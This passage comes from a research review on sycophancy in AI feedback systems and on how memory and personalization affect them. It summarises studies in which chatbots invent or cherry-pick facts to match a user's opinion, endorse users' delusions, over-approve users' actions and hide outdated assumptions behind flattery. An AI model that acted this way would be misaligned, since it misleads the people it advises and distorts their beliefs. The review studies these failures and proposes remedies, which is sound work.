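| Liang and colleagues | A request for kindness or rigor | Judging work too leniently or too harshly | More bias, in both directions |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of sycophancy. PersistBench, a test of AI memory described in *Memadapter* (2026), counts adapting style, tone or format to the user as personalization, and adapting facts or morals as sycophancy. By that standard, the extra emotional validation that Kelley and Riedl found isn't sycophancy, though it would be under a broader definition.

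Reducing one form of sycophancy doesn't always reduce another. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested several ways of making models less sycophantic. Some made critiques of poems and arguments much less positive, but the models still accepted the user's framing of a problem almost every time.

The model's role matters too, though perhaps less than Kelley and Riedl's figures suggest, since a critic has more than one role. Commenting on a draft is close to giving advice, but if the statistician writes back to defend the derivation, the exchange becomes a debate.

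The most important difference may be what the model was told about the person. When Litvak and Liu's models were told that someone had chest tightness, they had a reason to object to a marathon. A person's mistaken belief only gives a model something to agree with. But facts about a person can also make a model more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl's models conceded more in a debate about biofuel after they were told their opponent's age and job.

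A better test is whether the information is relevant to the question the critic has to answer. Chest tightness matters when deciding whether to run a marathon, but whether biofuel reduces emissions has nothing to do with an opponent's age. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) and similar benchmarks now check whether models use a memory when they should and ignore it when they shouldn't.

Information about a person can be relevant to one part of a judgement and not to another. If harsh reviews upset a statistician, that is relevant to how a reviewer delivers the verdict, but not to the verdict itself.

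## Whether personalized feedback narrows what people think and write

One lenient verdict on the derivation probably does the statistician little harm. But an AI system with memory might comment on everything the statistician writes for years. If it always favors what they already think, they may stop considering alternatives. That would narrow their thinking, even if people in general stayed as different from each other as ever. A separate worry is that people could become more alike, which could happen if millions of authors took advice from one critic that knew nothing about any of them.

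### How agreement can feed on itself

Suppose the statistician is 60% sure that newspaper readers will put up with the derivation. An AI system praises it, the statistician sounds pleased, and the system saves a note that this user likes mathematical detail. Because of the note, the system praises the algebra in the next essay too. The statistician takes this as a second opinion, becomes more confident, and is more likely to welcome the same comment next time.

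How much surer the statistician should become depends on how often the critic would have disagreed. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(critic agrees | author is right) / P(critic agrees | author is wrong)

If a critic praises the derivation 90% of the time when readers would tolerate it and 30% of the time when they wouldn't, the praise is three-to-one evidence that they would. Praise from a critic who would give it either way is not evidence, because the two probabilities are equal.

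Now suppose the statistician mistakes the second critic for the first. The statistician starts out 60% confident, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. One compliment raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and another raises them to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. The statistician should still be 60% sure. Even an honest critic's second compliment would be weaker evidence than the first if it came from rereading a note about the first one.

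### Formal models of sycophantic advice

Several papers from 2026 model this loop mathematically. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and wants to know which of two answers is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it must invent something.

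The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds by 1.5. Twelve more reports on one side than on the other are enough for 99% confidence. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the wrong answer. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helped but didn't solve the problem, because true facts can also support the wrong answer. In the model, a fact picked at random does so 40% of the time, but at least one of two facts does so 64% of the time. A user who has started to believe the wrong answer will therefore usually hear something true in its favour. Similarly, a critic could mislead the statistician with only true remarks, by praising the algebra as correct and never mentioning its length.

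Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was. These users were misled far less often. They could detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one could still mislead them. For these users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

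Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related conclusion with a short derivation. A person sees some evidence *d*₀, forms a hypothesis and tells the AI, which replies with an example *d*₁ chosen to fit that hypothesis. The person wrongly treats the example as a random sample from the world. Averaged over people and examples, the belief in any hypothesis *h* doesn't move:

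E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

Talking longer makes individuals more certain but brings the group no closer to the truth. If a hundred authors each started 60% sure that a derivation should stay, and voiced each opinion in proportion to their confidence in it, about 60 would end up nearly certain that it should stay and about 40 nearly certain that it should go, regardless of which is right.

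*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models the strength of the feedback loop as *a* = *a*ₑ × *a*_f, where *a*ₑ is how strongly the assistant echoes the user and *a*_f is how much the user loves flattery. The user's ordinary scepticism counteracts the loop. If the user has no initial bias, the loop overcomes this scepticism once *a* exceeds 2*r*, where *r* is the rate at which the user would otherwise drift between the two opinions. When *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and at *a* = 2 the user settles at about 90% confidence in one of the opinions.

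Because the loop's strength depends on the assistant's sycophancy multiplied by the user's response to flattery, someone indifferent to flattery would be safe even with a very sycophantic assistant. This is more optimistic than Chandra and colleagues' result for wary users. But the difference mostly disappears when the assistant cherry-picks its sources, because in Ghosh and colleagues' model cherry-picking creates a second loop that doesn't depend on flattery.

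Another model is closer to the problem of a critic with old notes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers an assistant whose picture of the user's values is out of date. Users normally rely on such an assistant less as the error grows, but sycophancy hides the error. The probability that a user keeps relying on it is

exp(−*γ*(1 − *s*) × error²)

where *γ* is the user's sensitivity to the error and *s* is the degree of sycophancy, from 0 to just under 1. If an error would cut use to 14% without sycophancy, then *s* = 0.8 keeps it at 67%. The statistician might have lost interest in long derivations a year ago and not notice that the system still caters to them, because its comments are so pleasant.

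These models show that the loop can happen, even to people who reason well from what they believe about the critic, but not how often it does. Real authors also hear from editors and readers, and in Ghosh and colleagues' model, strong enough outside evidence can correct a deluded user's beliefs.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people. Each person saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. An AI then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and said how confident they were. These are the results for four of the five versions of the AI:

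| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people who saw random sequences still didn't find the rule, but they became less sure of their wrong guesses. People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 did worst and became slightly more confident. The person's latest guess was enough to produce this effect, without a profile. However, number puzzles are very different from essays, and participants had little at stake.

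Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. They found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma and read one reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. The AI either approved or disapproved of what the person had done.

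People who received approval rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live chats. Approval also raised trust in the AI by 6% to 9% and made people 13% more willing to return to it. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

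One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the harm seems to have come from the verdict rather than the delivery. The approving replies also included less about the other person's point of view. A critic who flatters an essay's writer might neglect its readers in the same way.

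Cheng and colleagues tested flattery, not personalization, so the experiments can't show whether notes about a user would make the effects larger. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people humbler rather than approval making them more certain.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found much more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared talking to an AI with not talking to one. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers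 who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the chats to push people apart.

This is likely because even a flattering adviser mentions things the person hadn't thought of. On tasks with a right answer, the chats made people more accurate. A more sycophantic version of the AI brought people together less, but didn't push them further apart than having no chat.

So flattering advice can be worse than honest criticism but better than no advice. The statistician may learn something useful from an AI system that is too kind about the derivation. But someone who uses that system instead of asking a frank colleague could be worse off.

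### Whether people reward agreement

The loop also depends on users rewarding agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants did, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that people like agreement only up to a point.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people rated the version that put accuracy before agreement about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary version for respect and 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. The two deliberately sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one.

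But the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. When a user claimed to like a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting ever more praise. If so, the loop could keep models about as flattering as they are now, but it wouldn't make them steadily more flattering.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people draft two complaint emails, get feedback from one of the four versions, and revise. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. This is the most direct evidence here about feedback on people's own writing, and it shows no harm from flattery. But a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy to write for bad feedback to matter, and another language model graded the emails.

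### What a profile leaves out

An AI system can also narrow what people consider without flattering them, by leaving out options it predicts they wouldn't want. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a set of tests called PRISK. The researchers gave 13 models a user profile, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences.

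One of PRISK's three measures is *irrelevant personalization*, which means bringing up personal details that don't help answer the question. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics. Another is *sycophantic bias*, which means siding with the user when the user is at fault, or slanting a supposedly neutral assessment towards what the user prefers. For example, GPT-5.4 stressed Hegel's obscurity when asked to evaluate him for someone who found German philosophy obscure.

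The remaining measure, *preference narrowing*, is about omitted options. Wang and colleagues took 100 requests for advice and 50 imaginary users. For each request, they pooled the suggestions that the models made to all of the users and then had a model mark which ones would be useful to each user. If *A* is the set of suggestions useful to a particular user and *C* is the set that the user's answers contain, then

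useful-item recall = |*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|

An answer that contains half of the useful suggestions scores 50%. This is a fairer test than counting suggestions, because leaving out a useless one doesn't lower the score.

The table gives averages over the 13 models. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a lower score means a larger problem.

| Measure | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
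| Freedom from irrelevant personalization | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Freedom from sycophantic bias | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both a profile and memories, useful-item recall fell by 41.7 percentage points, about half its original value. Most of the drop came from the profile. Users can't easily tell that a suggestion is missing if they have never seen it, and people who rated the usefulness of the answers hardly noticed the drop. They gave the answers an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.6 without personal information.

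The direction of the effect is clear, but its size isn't. In a separate analysis of 800 responses, a profile lowered recall by only about 5.5 points. With both kinds of information, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall was 30.6% in the main results but 62.5% in a check with the same number of memories. The users and their memories were also largely invented. A short list of good suggestions may be what a busy person wants, even though it scores badly.

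The omissions varied with the user's age, gender and health. When imaginary users asked about ways to earn extra income, the models steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital jobs. They steered women towards selling crafts, and didn't suggest consulting to people in poor health. A critic might similarly never suggest a more ambitious structure to an author it had classed as a beginner. The author would get consistent, well-fitted advice but might never learn about the other options.

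When told to consider first whether they needed the personal information, some models included almost no irrelevant details. The instruction reduced omissions much less. GPT-5.4-mini's recall rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached with no personal information. A model can easily stop mentioning a user's job while the job still determines what it suggests.

### One critic for everyone

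A critic that knows nothing about the author might not be safer than a personalized one, because if millions of people use the same impersonal critic, they could all come to share its taste.

A simple calculation shows how. Let *x* be some feature of an author's style, such as average sentence length, and let *t* be what the critic favours. Suppose each round of feedback moves the author a fraction *w* of the way towards *t*:

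new *x* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wt*

If two authors have the same critic, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − *w* with each essay. If *w* is 0.1, 35% of the gap is left after ten essays. This happens even if neither author flatters the critic or knows that the other exists.

If a critic took each author's current style as the target, so that *t* = *x*, the two authors' styles would stay different, but neither would ever change. This is the narrowing that the personalized loop produces. If the target were instead what the critic expects from the author's age group or country, authors within each group would grow alike while the groups stayed different. The PRISK results on extra income suggest this is a real danger, since the models based their suggestions partly on stereotypes.

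*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) provides experimental evidence that AI suggestions can make people's writing more alike. The experiment randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write with or without an AI that suggested words as they typed. The writing tasks were designed to bring out cultural practices and values. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. They also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, presumably because the Americans had less to correct.

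That fits Malaviya and colleagues' finding that chatbots' ordinary answers seem to suit Western users best. The paper calls the result "AI colonialism", which is a lot to conclude from one set of writing tasks, but one would expect a critic that assumes a single default reader to cause this shift in style.

A writer can accept a suggested phrase with one keystroke, but feedback like "this paragraph needs an example" leaves the writer to think of the example. The writing tutor who never gives students more than four words in a row had noticed the danger of supplying the wording. Feedback without replacement text probably does less than autocomplete to make people's writing alike, though it can still make everyone's essays follow the same plan.

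Personalization might preserve some differences, because users with different preferences would get different output. When Bensal and colleagues tested creative tasks, the output of models with a memory system matched the user's previously expressed preferences 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 47% to 55% when the models had the chat history instead. In PRISK, reversing an imaginary user's preference reversed the slant of 94.8% of the responses.

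But these differences are in what the models wrote, not in what people wrote afterwards. The preferences in Bensal and colleagues' creative tasks were also irrelevant to those tasks. A system that puts jazz into all of one user's stories and football into all of another's keeps the two sets of stories distinct, but makes each set more repetitive.

Telling the critic the purpose and readers of each piece would help with the repetition. The critic would push the statistician towards plain words for a newspaper and full derivations for a journal, so the same author would keep practising both. This would do less to stop different people's writing from becoming alike, because the critic might push every newspaper essay towards the same ideal. To avoid that, it would have to allow for several good ways to write one.

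### What happens over months and years

The experiments with people were too short to settle whether these effects build up over time. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a single reply or conversation, and Batista and Griffiths's puzzle had three rounds. Wang and colleagues didn't follow real users over time. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations, and MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article about that study, warns that long-term users may end up in an echo chamber. But the study measured changes in the models' answers, not in the students' opinions.

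*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real conversations between chatbots and users with delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the records better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, as the loop predicts. However, these users weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot, and a sample chosen for delusions can't show how often ordinary users get into such a loop.

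A little evidence points the other way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than other people did. If years of sycophantic advice had made them rigid, they should have moved less. But frequent users may have been more open to advice from the start.

A better test would randomly assign authors to a critic that remembers them or one that doesn't, and follow them for a year. At the beginning and end, each author would write several pieces without help, for different readers. If the critic that remembers narrows an author's range, that author's last pieces should be more like one another than the first ones were. If the impersonal critic makes everyone write alike, its authors' last pieces should be more like other people's than their first ones were.

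## How AI systems can use personal knowledge when giving feedback

Companies already sell AI systems that remember their users, so they have to decide how to use that memory before anyone finishes a year-long experiment. Besides switching memory on or off, they can have the system judge the work without using its notes about the author, or have it ask the author for facts that memory would often get wrong.

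### Judging before reading the notes

An AI system can judge a piece of work before it sees anything about the author. This is the order that Whitelegg proposed for university markers. In software, this takes two separate calls to a language model. The judging call gets the work, its purpose and a description of its readers, and produces a verdict. The advice call gets the verdict and the notes about the author as well, and writes the reply:

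verdict = *f*(work, purpose, readers)

reply = *g*(verdict, work, purpose, readers, person)

Because *f* doesn't include the person, two authors who submit the same essay to the same newspaper should get the same verdict, apart from random variation in the model's answers. Software can easily leave notes about the author out of a model call, whereas a human marker can't unlearn what they know about a student.

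In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide a reason to leave out notes about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages in which imaginary users made claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, more than any other context the researchers tried. Conversations with a different user also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Personal material seems to encourage agreement even when it concerns somebody else, so checking that the notes are accurate isn't enough to prevent this.

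No study seems to have directly tested the whole two-step arrangement, though some systems contain parts of it. In *FeedEval* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on essays, in some cases from scores that human graders had already given. In those cases the verdict came before the feedback, but the model had no notes about the writers. *PsyScore* (2026) describes a system that estimates a student's ability and matches its style of feedback to it, from explicit instruction for struggling students to intellectual challenge for advanced ones. The system doesn't tailor its feedback to anything else about the student.

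A proper test would have to examine the final reply, because the advice call could bury a correct verdict. Suppose the judging call misses 22% of the errors in a piece of maths, as Sonnet-4.6 did without a note in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, and the advice call then leaves out a share *d* of the errors it has been given. The author never hears about

22% + 78% × *d*

of the errors. This passes 29%, Sonnet-4.6's rate with a kindness note, once *d* is above about 9%, so an advice call that kindly dropped one error in ten would cancel the whole benefit. The software could guard against this with a further call that reads the reply without the notes and lists the faults an author would learn about from it. If the list is shorter than the verdict, the reply needs rewriting.

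These calls take time and cost money. The judging call may also lack necessary information. For example, the editor may have asked the statistician to put the algebra back, in which case the derivation may not be too long, but the only record of that request may be in the notes. The software should pass the request to the judging call because it concerns the essay's purpose, but leave out the statistician's pride in the algebra. Separating the two will usually be easy, but filtering mistakes could reintroduce the bias.

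### Asking what the piece is for

An author's purpose can change with every piece. An AI system could take the purpose from memory so that the author doesn't have to state it, but the remembered purpose may no longer apply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession and now wants a general overview. The old preference looks relevant, but following it would make the answer too narrow.

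A system can also ask the person what it needs to know, as some goal-based writing tools already do. Litvak and Liu found that a model lost usefulness by asking questions but regained it once it had the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, think that checking with users could partly solve the misuse of remembered preferences, but that it doesn't suit systems that have to work without a user present. For example, a system that reviews every draft in a newspaper's folder overnight can't ask the statistician anything, though it could read the editor's commissioning note.

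Asking the statistician who an essay is for may not be worth the interruption when the critic can already make a good guess. In the worked example about the drug-trial essay, knowing the readers was worth 2.5 when newspaper readers and specialists were equally likely. A critic who knows the readers scores 6 if the essay is for a newspaper and 5 if it is for specialists. Suppose 19 of the statistician's last 20 essays were for newspapers, so the probability that this one is too is 0.95. A critic who assumes a newspaper and recommends cutting the derivation then averages 5.5, and one who asks averages 5.95, so asking adds only 0.45.

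A good compromise might be to fill in the author's previous answer and let them change it. This takes one click, but some authors will accept the old answer without reading it. The system should probably ask instead when the draft doesn't look like the author's usual work, for instance when a newspaper writer submits twelve pages with a bibliography.

### Storing a preference with its situation

Some preferences are worth storing, but only if the system also records what they applied to. A note about a statistician could read "In March, asked for a shorter derivation in an essay for newspaper readers" instead of "dislikes technical detail". Liang and colleagues proposed storing memories with their scope, but didn't test the idea.

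In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted a user's memories under headings such as health, employment and finance instead of giving the model one long list. They didn't change the memories themselves. The best version, which let the sorting model add its own headings, reduced the share of cases in which a memory from one part of life wrongly affected an answer about another. The average reduction across seven models was about 9 percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share fell from 69% to 55%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories.

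But the headings hardly affected sycophancy, which fell from 96.5% of cases to about 95%. This isn't surprising, because a heading shows what a belief is about, not whether it is true. The statistician's belief that the drug works would be filed under "employment" or "health", where a critic of the drug-trial essay would look. Adding a date and an occasion wouldn't help much either, since "said in March that the drug works" is still on topic. Storing the situation seems a better remedy for preferences than for beliefs.

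The system also has to work out which part of the situation mattered. The statistician may have wanted a shorter derivation because of the readers, the word limit, or because that derivation was tedious. The author's reason, if they gave one, is probably the most useful thing to store. But more detailed notes reveal more about the author to anyone who gets hold of them.

### Teaching models when a memory applies

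Even when a system stores its notes carefully, the model still has to decide whether to use them. Researchers have built several benchmarks that test this decision. None covers feedback on people's work, but each resembles part of that task.

BenchPreS is the study closest to the question of how to deliver feedback. Models wrote formal messages, such as a letter to a tax agent, for ten imaginary users. They had about 150 facts about each user, including five preferences about things like tone and emojis. Three annotators had agreed which preferences suited each message. One model applied its user's preference for a comedian's perspective and told a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was "as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". All the models could list the preferences when asked, so recall wasn't the problem. Mistral 7B used the fewest unsuitable preferences,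 but it also used only half of the suitable ones. GPT-5.2 separated them best, using 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested something closer to advice. Each of its 1,227 pairs puts the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 sensibly picked the urn when choosing from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. All eight models usually followed the preference in both situations when they wrote their own replies.

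A critic could make the same mistake by helping the statistician keep a favourite derivation that the newspaper has no room for. Since models choose replies better than they write them, a critic might give better advice if it drafted several pieces, including some that ignore the author's preferences, and then picked one.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how personal knowledge affects a model's verdict. Of its 500 cases, 200 test whether a model answers an objective question in line with the user's stored beliefs. Another 200 test whether irrelevant memories affect the answer, and the remaining 100 test whether the model uses a memory when it should. Without this last group, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring its memory.

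Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models, with and without memory systems, on 1,700 cases drawn from long conversations involving 20 people. The cases cover irrelevant personal remarks, agreement with the user's mistakes, and repetition (giving nearly the same personalized answer to different questions).

| Benchmark | Measure | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
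| BenchPreS | Unsuitable preferences used | 38% (Mistral 7B) | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| PairPref | Pairs with both written answers right | 18.3% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 3.6% (Grok 4.6) |
| PersistBench | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | 4% (GPT-5.2) | 91% (Qwen3-235B, reasoning version) |
| PersistBench | Answer gave in to the user's stored beliefs | 59% (GPT-5.2) | 100% (three models) |
| PersistBench | Relevant memory not fully used | 2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 59% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
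| OP-Bench | Drop in score after adding memory | 26% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple retrieval) | 61% |

Some of the tests that produced these very poor results are harsher than ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would make models fail, and for both kinds of misuse they counted a case as failed if any of three attempts failed. If a single attempt fails with probability *r*, at least one of three independent attempts fails with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)³. So GPT-5.2's 59% failure rate could mean that as few as 26% of its single attempts failed. PairPref excludes answers that cover both possibilities, such as recommending one thing if the user is alone and another if they have company. Excluding them is reasonable when the model knows the situation, but a critic who doesn't know it should often give that kind of advice.

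Hu and colleagues also tried to find out why memory has this effect. A language model gives different amounts of attention to each word of its input, which affects how much that word contributes to the output. The models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after allowing for length. The memory systems also retrieved notes when nothing in memory was relevant, and the models often failed to ignore them. This explanation is plausible, but attention is only a rough guide to what caused an answer.

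Better recall doesn't stop an AI system from misusing what it remembers. With GPT-4o mini, the MemOS memory system scored 78% on a test of remembering past conversations, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. But on OP-Bench, where a higher score means less misuse, MemOS scored 42 and simple retrieval scored 56.

### Prompts, filters and training

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use memories only where they fit. For the formal messages in BenchPreS, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's misuse of preferences from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only 4 points. It helped less in PairPref, where a stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success only from 18% to 27%. This may be because a model can tell from the address alone that a tax agent doesn't want emojis, but in the coffee case it has to work out what the user can afford.

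A filter can remove memories before they reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. Their strictest filter cut sycophancy from 88% to 14% and eliminated the influence of irrelevant memories, but it also raised failures to use relevant memories from 20% to 97%. PairPref shows that relevance is the wrong test. A relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, because a preference for good coffee is relevant to a question about coffee whether or not the user can afford it.

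Training might do better. When models in BenchPreS succeeded, they often reasoned through the preferences one by one, considering whether each suited the recipient and excluding those that didn't. Yoon and colleagues suggest training on examples like this. The examples would have to show models leaving some preferences out, because reasoning alone made models use more of both the suitable and the unsuitable ones.

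The choice of training data also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between responses. In all three, people favoured the more agreeable response, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, but much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while people in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore use more of the data in which people preferred to be told they were wrong.

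The same team trained a small model with a grader that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the grader gave those values less weight. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result is more a warning than an estimate of the typical effect. Companies that train an AI critic to be supportive should check that it still finds faults.

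### Learning from people who know their own memories

Most of these benchmarks rely on invented users and on language models as judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead used 87 real people, who supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with personal memories that they could edit. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question with and without the memories, and the person who asked it said which answer they preferred.

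| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them wherever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

So on average, people barely preferred answers with memory, and pushing the model to use memory made people like its answers less. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's and GPT's answers with memory but Gemini's without it. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a big difference to the answer, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversations.

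LLM judges chose personalized answers much more often than users did. Among the pairs where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model, a program that scores answers for use in training, chose it 81% of the time. A company that relied on such judges could keep adding personalization that its users would rather not have.

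The researchers therefore built a reward model from the users' own choices. They compared each pair of answers on 12 features, such as length and whether the answer assumed too much about the user, and estimated

P(user prefers the answer with memory) = σ(*b* + **w** · **x**)

Here **x** holds the differences between the two answers, **w** holds the weight of each feature, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 55% for always choosing the answer without memory. The model's accuracy is close to the limit, because people who repeated the task three days later kept only 74% of their strong preferences.

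The weights are a little worrying for anyone who wants a good critic, because the two largest were for more headings and greater length. The relevance of the memories came third, followed by whether the answer's assumptions about the user were justified. A critic trained on such scores might learn to avoid presumptuous remarks, but also to write long reviews with lots of headings. People's preferences are good evidence of whether a personal remark is welcome, but not of whether a derivation is correct.

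### Letting users see and change the notes

Users can read and correct a system's notes about them, or switch the notes off to get a second opinion, only if they know the notes exist. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, researchers gave a model a summary of the user's past conversations and told it to tailor its answers to the summary without directly stating that it had one. They may have had good experimental reasons for this, but it would be a bad idea in a critic, because an author who gets a gentle review needs to know whether the essay or an old note made it gentle.

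Showing authors the system's notes about them doesn't reveal all the ways those notes affect the feedback. In the PRISK experiments, people hardly noticed that personalized answers had left out useful suggestions. A button that reruns the review without memory would let authors see what was left out and check whether memory had changed the verdict, which it shouldn't.

Separate switches would be even more useful. The statistician might let the system use a bad experience with reviewers to choose its tone but not its advice, or let it remember past mistakes but not feelings. But most people won't bother with the settings, so the defaults will matter more. Users can also make their notes worse, by deleting a record of a mistake they keep making or adding that they are usually right.

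### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the assistant should give feedback as "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The assistant may also push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests.

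OpenAI also wants users to be able to customize its models, and repeated this commitment in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. These aims can conflict when a user instructs the model to be nice about everything. Most of the conflict goes away if the model separates its verdict from how it delivers it. Users can reasonably choose a review's tone, length and even which subjects it covers, but not whether it judges their arithmetic to be correct. Jain and colleagues similarly think that a model giving personal advice should adapt to how users see themselves and still offer constructive guidance.

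*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and has final authority over the company's other guidance. It plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to it. The biases that Liang and colleagues found in Claude models show that this warning applies to feedback too. A company's stated aims for an AI critic help define what counts as a failure, but measuring how often the critic fails requires tests.

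### The statistician's essay

Suppose the statistician submits the drug-trial essay to an AI system designed this way. The system asks what the essay is for and who will read it. The judging call receives only the answers and the essay. It reports that the arithmetic is wrong, the derivation is too long and the aside about the placebo is clear.

The advice call then reads the notes.

| Stored note | Verdict | Advice | Delivery |
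|---|---|---|---|
| Made the same mistake with percentages in two earlier essays | No change | Explain the method and suggest a check before submitting | No change |
| The editor asked for the algebra back in the last draft | Judge the length again if the request still holds | Ask the editor about an appendix | No change |
| Harsh reviews of the last essay were upsetting | No change | No change | Avoid sarcasm and leave out trivial faults |
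| Convinced that the drug works | No change | Suggest a sceptical reader | No change |
| Wanted ruthless criticism of a journal paper in March | No change | No change | Ask whether this still applies |
| Teaches undergraduates | No change | Don't assume experience of writing for newspapers | No change |

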